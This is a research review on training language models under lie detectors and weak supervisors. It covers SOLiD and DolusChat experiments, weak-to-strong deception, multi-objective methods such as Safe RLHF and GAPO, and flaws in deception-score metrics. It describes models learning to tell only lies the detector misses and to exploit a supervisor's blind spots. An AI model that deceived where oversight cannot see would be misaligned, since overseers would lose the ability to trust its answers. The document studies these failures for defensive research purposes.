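Cundy and Gleave tested SOLiD on DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples they generated with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example has background facts, a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, a faulty filter has led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A response counts as deceptive if the given facts directly contradict it, whatever the model intended.

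The detector used 5% of the examples, including 325 for setting the threshold. Another 5% served for the final evaluation, and the remaining 58,500 supplied the preference pairs. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers by giving each response a reward and applying the Bradley–Terry model to the difference between the lie's reward and the truth's:

| Response | Reward | Chance that the labeller prefers it to the truth |
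|---|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 | σ(1) = 73% |
| Truth | 1 | – |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 | σ(−2) = 12% |

Cundy and Gleave's text gives about 5% for a detected lie, but their formula gives 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same rewards, also states 12%.

The detection rate, the share of lies that the detector catches, determines how often the labels favour a lie over the truth. At a rate of 70%, they do so in 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 73% = 30% of pairs. A model that could not tell which lies would go undetected should be honest, because a lie would earn an average reward of −0.1 and the truth earns 1. But a model that told only lies the detector misses would earn 2 every time. As Cundy and Gleave acknowledge, SOLiD does not remove the incentive to lie. The best-rewarded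 behaviour resembles weak-to-strong deception, because the model fails only where the overseer cannot see it.

Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful responses. With Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in these tests, the detector caught about 68% of lies while flagging 0.1% of truthful responses, and about 91% while flagging 1%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10%.

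### DPO and GRPO under a detector

Cundy and Gleave compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model trained on the same pairs. Under GRPO, the language model writes eight new responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more probable. A penalty of strength β limits drift from a reference model, a copy of the language model fine-tuned on the labellers' chosen responses.

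| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Drift penalty | Lies among the trained model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | Default | 93% |
| GRPO | about 68% | Weak | about 90% |
| GRPO | 95% | Default | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | Default | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | Any tested | Under 10% |

GPT-4o judged which responses were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so differences of a few points are unreliable. But judging errors cannot explain the difference between 8% and 93%.

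GRPO's results changed abruptly with the detection rate. Below roughly 70%, more than 85% of responses were lies, while above 90% the models were mostly honest at all three sizes tested (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). Under DPO, lying increased gradually as detection worsened and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model already lied in 22% of its responses, so DPO mostly avoided making the model worse.

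The difference probably arises because GRPO lets the model explore different responses. Suppose seven of its eight responses are truthful and one is a lie that the detector would miss, and the reward model has learned the labellers' rewards accurately. The average reward is 1.125, so the lie scores 0.875 above average, each truthful response scores 0.125 below, and training favours the lie. DPO has only one fixed pair of responses per question, which makes it hard for the model to learn which kinds of lies the detector misses.

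The lying rates fit this explanation. With 82% detection, the labels favour the lie in 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied 15% of the time. With 57% detection, they favour the lie in 38% of pairs, yet the GRPO model lied 93% of the time. DPO seems to have learned that truthful responses are usually preferred, while GRPO found the cases where lies are preferred.

A strong drift penalty also kept models trained with GRPO honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, lying fell steeply as the penalty's weight, β, increased. At about 90%, β mattered much less, probably because the data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to prefer them. In DPO, changing β made no significant difference. However, the penalty can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has, and in weak-to-strong training the reference model would have learned from the weak supervisor's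 mistakes.

Better reward models could raise the detection rate needed to make a policy honest. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences, as a stand-in for a more capable one. With it, GRPO needed a detection rate of about 75% to produce an honest policy, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) provides some further support for training on fixed pairs. Wehner and Fritz had a 1-billion-parameter model write five responses to each toxic comment, used an activation detector to pick the least and most toxic, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. Detectors not used in training still ranked a toxic response above a non-toxic one 94% of the time, compared with 87% after training on pairs chosen by a text classifier.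 These results are noisy and come from single runs, but they show no sign that the model learned to hide toxicity from the detectors.

Yang and colleagues also used fixed pairs in their preference optimization tests with SimPO and DPO. If models find weaknesses in oversight more easily during online training, the deception scores from these tests could understate the problem, and other countermeasures need online tests too.

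### The cost of review

In the main experiment, half of the 120,000 responses were lies. A detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of truthful responses would send 48,600 responses to reliable labellers, and training it would require another 6,000 labels. With that many reliable labels, lying would reduce reward on average even if the responses to check were chosen at random.

The detector is more useful when lies are rare. Suppose 10% of responses are lies, and the developers train a cheaper detector on 300 of them. The detector catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful responses. SOLiD would then need 18,000 reliable labels, and the average reward for a lie would be −0.4. If reliable labellers put the same effort into checking responses at random, the average reward for a lie would be 1.55 by Cundy and Gleave's formula (they print 1.475), which is higher than the reward for a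 truthful response.

A variant called SOLiD-Defer saves the cost of review by rejecting every flagged response, including truthful ones. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, it worked about as well as SOLiD at detection rates of 80–90%, but lying rose again at detection rates above 90%, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this rise. In their tests, both versions produced undetected lies at a rate of roughly 10–20% when the detection rate was 90% or more.

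### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and adjusted the drift penalty so that models of every size drifted by about the same amount. They measured undetected deception, the share of responses that are lies and pass a detector with a fixed threshold.

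With a 99% detection rate during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was robust only at detection rates of 80% or more, and the largest model was run once. At detection rates up to 80%, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies, but the larger reference models lied less, which helped to offset this. Part of the decline therefore comes from starting with a more honest model.

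Detectors trained on different material wrongly flagged many more truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a 90% detection rate, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. These detectors led to similar rates of undetected deception, but reviewing so many truthful responses would remove most of the savings.

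False alarms also rose when the detector learned from other models' text and then scored the trained model's own responses. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the detector flagged more than half of truthful responses at high detection rates. Training the detector on the model's own responses reduced these false alarms.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) showed in *Features as Rewards* that detectors can also supply the reward directly. Their detectors flagged claims that Gemma-3-12B had probably made up, then rewarded the model for good retractions and corrections. During training, the reward detectors read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not evade them just by changing its own activations. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The rest depended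 on flagging and correcting claims while the model was in use.

The reward detectors worked equally well on the trained model's activations, which suggests that the model had not learned to evade them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled the data for these detectors, partly using web search, and a weak supervisor could not provide labels of that quality on cases beyond its knowledge.

### What carries over to weak-to-strong deception

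A lie detector may not flag the harmful response in the electricity pair, because a list of five ways to steal electricity can be accurate and no background fact contradicts it. Under implicit conflict, the detector would have to identify responses that the strong model represents as harmful, so Wehner and Fritz's toxicity detector is a closer match than one trained on DolusChat. The comparison is still limited, because people can usually recognize toxicity from the text.

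The lies in DolusChat are also visible to anyone who can read the background facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would do better there than an activation detector. A weak supervisor needs a detector that can reveal failures the text conceals, and success on DolusChat does not show that activation detectors can do this.

The incentives also differ, because Cundy and Gleave's cheap labellers prefer undetected lies, whereas Yang and colleagues' weak supervisor simply makes mistakes. Applying a detector to the harmlessness labels would leave the pressure from the helpfulness data unchanged, but it could still help by correcting labels on topics where the supervisor is weak. Unlike the high-confidence filter, it would keep those topics in the training data.

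Reliable labels are the hardest condition to reproduce. In the strong-known, weak-unknown area, the supervisor can neither label examples for the detector nor review the responses the detector flags. SOLiD-Defer avoids the review, but the detector would still have to learn from cases the supervisor can judge and detect lies in cases the supervisor cannot.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives some evidence that lie detectors can generalize beyond the cases they were trained on. Detectors trained only on easy questions, in contexts where the model's answers were trustworthy, still recovered much of the truth on hard questions in contexts where the model answered untruthfully.

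Other tests are less encouraging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that detectors trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Preference training can reward such lies. A detector could also learn some feature other than truth, and Canavan and colleagues warn that humans may be unable to detect such features.

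Lies that a model has learned through training are especially hard to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained two Qwen models to hide various beliefs and behaviours, such as a belief about the user's gender. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers, for which guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81–0.85 when the original models were prompted to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose hidden beliefs were visible there. Weak-to-strong deception also arises through training, so good results on prompted lies are weak evidence that a detector would catch it.

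In SOLiD, the detector reads the model's activations before preference training. The same timing in Yang and colleagues' test would prevent the helpfulness data from distorting the signal, but the detector might still work poorly where the supervisor is weak. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful responses on topics the supervisor knows and 55% on other topics, which make up a fifth of the data. Its overall detection rate is 87%, which looks fairly safe, but 55% is in the range where models trained with GRPO learned to lie in the DolusChat experiments.

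Nobody has published a deception score for training with a detector under implicit conflict. A direct test would be to train a harmfulness detector on pairs the weak supervisor knows, then run it on all the weakly labelled pairs before the strong model's preference training. If the detector flagged only the response the supervisor had chosen, the other response would become the preferred one. Researchers could use ground truth to measure the detection rate in each of the four areas, then compare the resulting deception scores under DPO and GRPO.

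## Reducing the conflict between training goals

Even a perfect detector would leave the helpfulness data in the training set. Without that data, the tested model would get the same training as the reference model, so there would be no conflict tax and no deception score to calculate. Developers can't easily drop helpfulness, because a model trained only to be harmless may refuse most requests, but they may be able to make helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less.

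### A weaker conflict

Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the conflict in one experiment. Under explicit conflict with SimPO, they reduced the penalty weight α from 0.5 to 0.25, and the deception scores were consistently lower. They tried only these two values, with a single run for each pair of models.

The result may not carry over to implicit conflict. The explicit penalty strengthens the push from wrong weak labels, which occur only on cases the supervisor does not know. Halving α reduces that push from 1.5 to 1.25 times its normal strength, so the losses should become less concentrated in those cases. In implicit conflict, the helpfulness data can affect any topic, whether or not the supervisor knows it. Giving this data less weight should reduce losses overall, but the share of losses in the strong-known, weak-unknown area could stay the same.

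### Errors that remain without a conflict

Yang and colleagues also calculated an "absolute" deception score, with the strong model trained on ground truth as the reference. Among the cases that this model gets right and the weakly trained model gets wrong, it measures the share in the strong-known, weak-unknown area. Unlike the ordinary score, it can be above zero when harmlessness is the only goal.

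Without a conflicting goal, most of the absolute scores were well above zero in both reward modelling and preference optimization, and they rose as the gap between the models widened. They were lower than the scores with a conflicting goal, so removing the conflict would probably help, but it would not remove all errors of this kind.

As Yang and colleagues caution, wrong weak labels could produce these results on their own. Suppose a strong model copies its supervisor exactly, including its 1,000 errors on the test set. The supervisor's confidence is below 0.5 on all of them, so they count as cases it does not know. If the strong model would have got 600 of them right after training on ground truth, 300 with a confidence of at least 0.75, the absolute score is 300 / 600 = 0.5. A more capable model might have got 800 right, 560 with that confidence, for a score of 560 / 800 = 0.7. The score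 rises with capability even though both models only copied the supervisor.

### Reweighting the two goals

The simplest way to weaken an implicit conflict is to give the harmlessness loss a weight w and the helpfulness loss a weight 1 − w. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weighting with DPO, using 92,858 pairs to train models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the pairs, people judged the longer summary better. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 generally improved results on the goal with the larger weight and worsened results on the other.

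In weak-to-strong training, a larger weight on harmlessness also amplifies the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor labels 55 of 100 pairs about theft correctly and 45 incorrectly, the safe responses lead by 10, and tripling the weight makes that lead equivalent to 30. On a topic where it labels only 40 correctly, the unsafe responses lead by 20, and the same change makes that lead equivalent to 60. Reweighting should protect harmlessness on a topic only if the supervisor labels more than half of the pairs correctly.

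### Setting a limit on harm

Another option is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced an early version for language models. They had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the first set of judgments and a cost model on the second. A positive cost means that a response is harmful. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

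average reward − λ × average cost

The multiplier λ, which is at least 0, grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while the cost is below it, so the weight on avoiding harm adapts during training. In human evaluations, three rounds of this training made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and less harmful.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet the limit but settled for an average, because it is difficult to guarantee the safety of every possible response with reinforcement learning. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that a model can meet an average limit and still produce harmful responses. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful. They started with a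 model that met the average limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer. When they counted only positive costs, so that safe responses could no longer offset harmful ones, the number of unsafe responses fell.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and aims to provide a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses preference pairs directly to maximize one goal while setting minimum levels for the others.

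All of these limits depend on someone recognizing harm. In the weak-to-strong setting, the cost model would learn from the weak supervisor's labels. If that model assigned a negative cost to the list of ways to steal electricity, the list would pass even a limit applied to every response.

### Adjusting gradients that conflict

Training can also handle the conflict at each update. Each goal has a gradient, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that improves that goal fastest. Two gradients conflict when their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is negative. In that case, a small step along one goal's gradient makes the other goal worse.

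A model with only two weights might have a harmlessness gradient h = (1, 1) and a helpfulness gradient u = (−4, 1). Their dot product is negative (−4 + 1 = −3), so they conflict. Adding them gives an update of (−3, 2), which makes harmlessness worse because its dot product with h is −1.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a way to protect safety while a model learns a user's task. When the dot product is negative, the method removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. With helpfulness as the task, this gives

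corrected u = u − (u·h / h·h) × h = (−4, 1) + 1.5 × (1, 1) = (−2.5, 2.5)

The dot product with h is now 0, so the corrected gradient no longer conflicts with harmlessness. The table compares the possible updates, with changes measured per unit of step size for a very small step.

| Update | Change in harmlessness | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| h + u | −1 | +14 |
| h + corrected u | +2 | +9.5 |
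| Corrected h + u | −1.5 | +17 |

The last row applies the same correction to the harmlessness gradient instead, which makes harmlessness worse than no correction, so the choice of gradient matters. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) corrects the safety gradient so that safety training does less damage to general abilities. *NeuronGuard* (2026) corrects one of the two gradients at random whenever they conflict, so that the same goal isn't always the one adjusted. In this example, that would improve harmlessness on about half of the updates and worsen it on the rest.

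Chen and colleagues' method is the closest in form to implicit conflict, because it combines two DPO losses. It takes the weighted sum of the gradients and shifts that sum towards the goal that would otherwise improve least. A cap based on the chosen weights stops the shift from favouring a low-priority goal too strongly. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness data with models of about 4 billion parameters, the method gave better trade-offs than plain reweighting. But when harmlessness had most of the weight, the models were slightly less harmless and much more helpful than those from competing methods. A developer worried about hidden harm might not want to trade harmlessness for helpfulness.

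No adjustment can satisfy two goals that require opposite responses. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts on which the goals always favor different responses, weighting one goal at 0.95 and the other at 0.05. After 100 updates, their method had lowered the first goal's loss from 0.41 to 0.12 but raised the second's from 1.41 to 2.19. With plain reweighting, the losses were 0.06 and 2.87.

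When training goals conflict, it may be better to change the prompts. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) attributes the conflict to some prompts that allow a model to score well on only one goal. The proposed method samples responses to find these prompts, then rewrites the prompts to bring in several goals. When a model was trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, its overall reward improved by 4.6% on average.

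### A measured trade-off on Mistral-7B

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAPO, a method that balances the goals without singling one out for protection. It builds on an older algorithm, multiple-gradient descent, which finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the goals' gradients. If this vector is not zero, a small step along it improves every goal.

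For the gradients above, the shortest vector is 0.8 × h + 0.2 × u = (0, 1), which improves both goals by exactly 1. Li and colleagues consider such equal progress a weakness, because one goal may already be nearly as good as it can get while the other still has far to go. GAPO therefore rescales the gradients first:

1. Calculate the gradient for each goal.
2. Divide each gradient by its length raised to a power p, which is 1 or 2.
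3. Find the weighted average of the rescaled gradients that has the shortest length.
4. Update the model in that direction and repeat.

With p = 1, both rescaled gradients have length 1, so the shortest average weights them equally. In the example, the update is about (−0.13, 0.47), which improves harmlessness by 0.34 and helpfulness by 1.00. These gains are proportional to the lengths of the original gradients, 1.41 and 4.12, on the assumption that a goal with a larger gradient has more room to improve.

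Li and colleagues applied GAPO to a Mistral-7B model already trained to follow instructions. They used reinforcement learning with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and calculated gradients only for the last layer to save memory. The table shows their results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
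|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Training only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness badly damaged the other goal, and the harmlessness-only model refused most prompts. GAPO with p = 1 improved both goals, achieving about 72% of the helpfulness gain from helpfulness-only training and 54% of the harmlessness gain from harmlessness-only training. Safe RLHF barely changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to the limit on harm, so λ quickly fell and training put less weight on reducing harm.

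The same reward models supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the scores could be too high for every trained model. When GPT-4o judged responses to separate sets of 129 ordinary and 83 adversarial prompts, GAPO with p = 1 also did better than Safe RLHF on both goals. Li and colleagues tested only one starting model and warn that the balance may differ for others.

### Where the remaining errors fall

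GAPO with p = 1 still left an average of 16% of responses harmful. This average does not show whether a weak supervisor could have recognized them, but there are reasons to expect that the supervisor would have missed many.

A wrong label can hide the conflict between helpfulness and true harmlessness. The methods in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* and *NeuronGuard* correct a gradient only when they detect a conflict. Suppose GPT-2 labels the list of theft methods as the safer response in a training pair like the one about stealing electricity. The harmlessness gradient then pushes the model towards the list, and the helpfulness gradient probably does too. If so, their dot product is positive, and *Gradient Surgery* and *NeuronGuard* would leave both gradients unchanged. GAPO rescales the gradients at every update, but a weighted average of two gradients that push towards the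 list also pushes towards it.

Averaging adds to the problem because training calculates each gradient over a batch of pairs, and topics on which the supervisor's correct and incorrect labels nearly cancel out contribute little to the harmlessness gradient. Correcting the helpfulness gradient therefore mainly protects topics that the supervisor labels consistently. For example, losses might fall from 150 to 40 on cases the supervisor knows, but only from 100 to 60 in the strong-known, weak-unknown area. If there were no other losses, the model would make fewer harmful judgments in total, but the deception score would rise from 0.40 to 0.60.

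This prediction is based on how the methods work, because nobody has published a deception score for any of them. Osooli and colleagues measured blind-spot deception in four training pipelines, but none used a multi-objective method. *PEO* (2025), which presents a method for improving helpfulness and harmlessness together, leaves weak-to-strong generalization for future work.

Researchers could test the prediction by adding each method to Yang and colleagues' implicit conflict test and counting the losses in all four areas. They would also have to measure accuracy on new helpfulness pairs, because a method could reduce the conflict tax just by teaching the model less about helpfulness. To find out whether wrong labels hide conflicts, they could calculate the harmlessness gradient for the same training pairs with weak labels and with ground truth, and compare how often each conflicts with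 the helpfulness gradient.

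## Whether a lower deception score means less deception

The deception score is a share of the conflict tax, not a count of errors, so it can fall while hidden errors increase. It can also rise while harmful judgments become rarer.

### Counting errors as well as shares

Suppose the reference model, a strong model trained without a conflicting goal, gets 3,000 of 4,000 test cases right, and 900 of those 3,000 are in the strong-known, weak-unknown area. Adding helpfulness data flips 300 of the 3,000 from right to wrong, including 120 in that area. The table compares this with two invented countermeasures, A and B, that leave all 3,000 correct.

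| | No countermeasure | Countermeasure A | Countermeasure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flipped | 300 | 150 | 600 |
| Flipped in the area | 120 | 60 | 150 |
| Deception score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Flip rate in the area | 120 / 900 = 13.3% | 60 / 900 = 6.7% | 150 / 900 = 16.7% |
| Flip rate elsewhere | 180 / 2,100 = 8.6% | 90 / 2,100 = 4.3% | 450 / 2,100 = 21.4% |

Countermeasure A halves the hidden errors, but the deception score stays at 0.40. Countermeasure B adds 30 hidden errors and 270 errors elsewhere, and the score falls to 0.25. A researcher who looked only at the score would choose B.

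The flip rates show how much damage the conflict does and where. Without a countermeasure, a case in the area is about 1.6 times as likely to flip as a case elsewhere. Under A, both rates halve, so the ratio stays the same. Under B, a case in the area is less likely to flip than other cases, but only because B does so much damage elsewhere.

This matters for the published results because Yang and colleagues compared scores rather than counts. Their high-confidence filter did not lower the score, but it could still have reduced the number of hidden errors, as A does. Bootstrapping lowered the score and raised accuracy, which makes B's pattern unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Anyone with the confidences from those runs could settle both questions by counting the flips.

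### What chance alone would produce

Yang and colleagues compare the deception score with the area's share of all test cases. The fairer baseline is the area's share of the cases the strong model gets right without the conflict, because only those can become part of the conflict tax. If the conflict turned right answers wrong at random, the score would equal that share on average.

In the example, suppose the area contains 1,000 of the 4,000 test cases. Its share of all cases is 0.25, but its share of the correct ones is 900 / 3,000 = 0.30. A score of 0.40 is then 0.10 above chance, not 0.15.

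The fairer base is larger whenever the reference model is more accurate inside the area than outside it. Higher accuracy inside is plausible, because the cases outside include all those that the strong model cannot judge confidently even after training on ground truth. But wrong weak labels could make the model misjudge so many cases inside the area that the fairer base is smaller. Yang and colleagues do not report the numbers needed to tell which is true.

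With either base, one can work out how much more often cases flip inside the area than outside it:

relative flip rate = [score / (1 − score)] ÷ [area's share / (1 − area's share)]

In the example, the formula gives (0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.30 / 0.70) = 1.56, which matches the flip rates in the table. The following results come from applying it to the three strong models that GPT-2-XL supervised, with the area's share of all test cases as the base.

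| Strong model | Relative flip rate, implicit conflict | Relative flip rate, explicit conflict |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Dividing the score by the area's share gives about 2.3 for all three models under implicit conflict. This compares the area with an average that includes the area itself, so it understates the difference when the area is large. The relative flip rate is slightly higher for Mistral-7B, which gives some support to Yang and colleagues' view that stronger models are more likely to fail in that area.

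But the support is weak. If Mistral-7B's conflict tax were 250 cases, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2.5 to 4.2 around its value of 3.3. Using the fairer base could also change all three values.

### Fragile judgments

Even a score well above chance would not show that the strong model exploits its supervisor's ignorance. Training on labels that are often wrong may leave the model's judgments on questions the supervisor doesn't understand so close to 50:50 that almost any further training could reverse them. This is an inference from how the training works, and nobody has tested it directly.

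A small change could flip the judgment on the pair about stealing electricity, because the reference model's confidence was only 0.53. Suppose extra training halves the ratio of the two responses' per-token probabilities on a random half of the cases and doubles it on the rest. Halving lowers a confidence of 0.53 to 0.36, which flips the judgment, but lowers 0.90 only to 0.82. Among correct judgments, halving flips those that started below 0.67 and no others.

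If 40% of the correct judgments inside the area started below 0.67, compared with 25% outside, the flip rates would be 20% and 12.5%. Cases inside the area would flip 1.6 times as often as those outside, as in the example above, even though the disturbance was random and contained no information about the supervisor.

Yang and colleagues do have evidence for a stronger reading. Under explicit conflict, the relative flip rate rises from 1.3 to 6.7, which growth in the area cannot explain. They also took the cases that the reference model got right, plotted them by the confidence of the two models trained on ground truth, and marked the ones that flipped. As the strong model became more capable, the flips shifted towards the strong-known, weak-unknown area. The strong model judges these cases firmly after training on ground truth, so one might expect them to be among the last to flip.

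Fragility could explain much of this. A case can be easy for a model trained on ground truth but close to 50/50 for the same model trained on weak labels, as the electricity pair was. The steep rise under explicit conflict is harder to explain this way, but the explicit penalty also pushes the model more strongly towards harmful judgments where the weak label is wrong.

Comparing cases on which the reference model was equally confident would test the fragility explanation without training new models. If cases in the area flip no more often than others that started between 0.50 and 0.55, and the same holds at higher confidences, fragility would be enough to explain the concentration. If cases in the area still flip more often, something else must be contributing.

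### Retraining with another seed

A control run can show how many flips would have happened without the conflicting goal. The simplest control repeats the reference run with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training data and any random starting values. Some cases will flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Accuracy may not change at all, but the deception score doesn't count flips from wrong to right, so two runs with no conflicting goal would still produce an apparent conflict tax and a deception score.

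These flips can be numerous. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68.4%. Between one run and another, an average of about 10.5% of the cases went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. On the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, 2.6% changed in each direction.

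In a test set of 4,000 cases, those rates would produce about 418 and 104 flips from right to wrong, compared with 300 in the example. Yang and colleagues' SimPO runs may vary less, because fine-tuning RoBERTa adds a randomly initialized layer and SimPO does not.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how many cases would change in a rerun. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that the share of cases on which two models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two models that each score 70% could therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of cases.

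Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained small chemistry classifiers on resampled data. Across nine datasets, average accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between two retrainings, but 8.0% to 21.8% of individual predictions changed. Resampling the data disturbs training more than changing the seed, so a seed control would probably show smaller differences.

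Prastalo and Jablonka also found that retraining the model once more helps identify the unstable cases. When they ranked cases by how much the two models' predictions differed, the top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the flips. This worked better on every dataset than ranking by one model's uncertainty. Evaluators of weak-to-strong training could use the same idea by training several reference models and counting a flip only if all of them got the case right.

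More seeds would also show whether a change in the score is larger than the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same model three times to reason in Greek and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data and training recipe that they had measured. They use a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference:

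runs per group ≈ 21 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

Nobody has published the standard deviation of the deception score between runs. If it were 0.05, detecting a drop of 0.10 would take about six runs with the countermeasure and six without, and detecting a drop of 0.05 would take about 21 of each.

### Adding neutral data

A seed control does not measure the effect of training on 4,000 additional pairs. The evaluator can measure it by replacing the helpfulness data with the same number of neutral pairs and counting the flips again.

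In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) show why both controls matter. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a model trained on the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, although randomness in generating the responses contributed to the difference. Training on the instruction data made every model more harmful, even though the data included no safety-related questions.

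Fraser and colleagues then had one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. This made it far less harmful than training on the human-written answers did. The content or style of the new text therefore seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

A good neutral dataset should resemble the helpfulness data in length, style and unfamiliarity, but its labels should favor something unrelated, such as consistent spelling. Another option is to keep the helpfulness pairs and assign their labels at random. The model would then train on the same text, but the labels wouldn't consistently favor the more helpful response.

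Training on random labels can sometimes change a model's score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about the cause. An evaluator who had tested only the correct rewards on Qwen would have credited them with the entire gain. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiments, by contrast, correct rewards cut the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it roughly unchanged.

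The following invented results show how the controls could change the interpretation of a deception score of 0.40.

| Change from the reference run | Cases flipped | Flipped in the area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Neutral data | 180 | 72 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness data | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |

Here the helpfulness data causes about 48 more hidden errors than neutral data, so the conflict is harmful. But the errors are no more concentrated in the area than those caused by a new seed, which fits the fragility explanation. If the neutral data had flipped only 54 cases in the area, its score would have been 0.30, the level expected by chance. The conflict would then account for 66 more hidden errors out of 120 additional flips (55%), and fragility alone would be a poor explanation.

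### Blind-spot deception

Osooli and colleagues propose a measure that needs fewer models. Blind-spot deception requires the weak supervisor, the strong model trained on its labels, and a test set with ground truth, but no strong model trained on ground truth and no reference run. Its formula is

blind-spot deception = (errors where the strong model's confidence is below 0.5 − τ and the supervisor's is within τ of 0.5) / (all the strong model's errors)

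Both confidences refer to the truly better response. With τ = 0.25, the value in the main analysis, a pair counts only if the strong model's confidence is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. After helpfulness training, Mistral-7B's confidence on the electricity pair was 0.30 and GPT-2's was 0.43, so the pair would not count at τ = 0.25, but it would at τ = 0.10.

The deception score cannot show whether the strong model would have judged a case correctly with better labels, or whether a conflicting goal caused the error. The score is also a share, blind-spot errors divided by all errors, so it can rise even when a countermeasure reduces both. If blind-spot errors fell from 100 to 80 and all errors fell from 400 to 200, the score would rise from 0.25 to 0.40.

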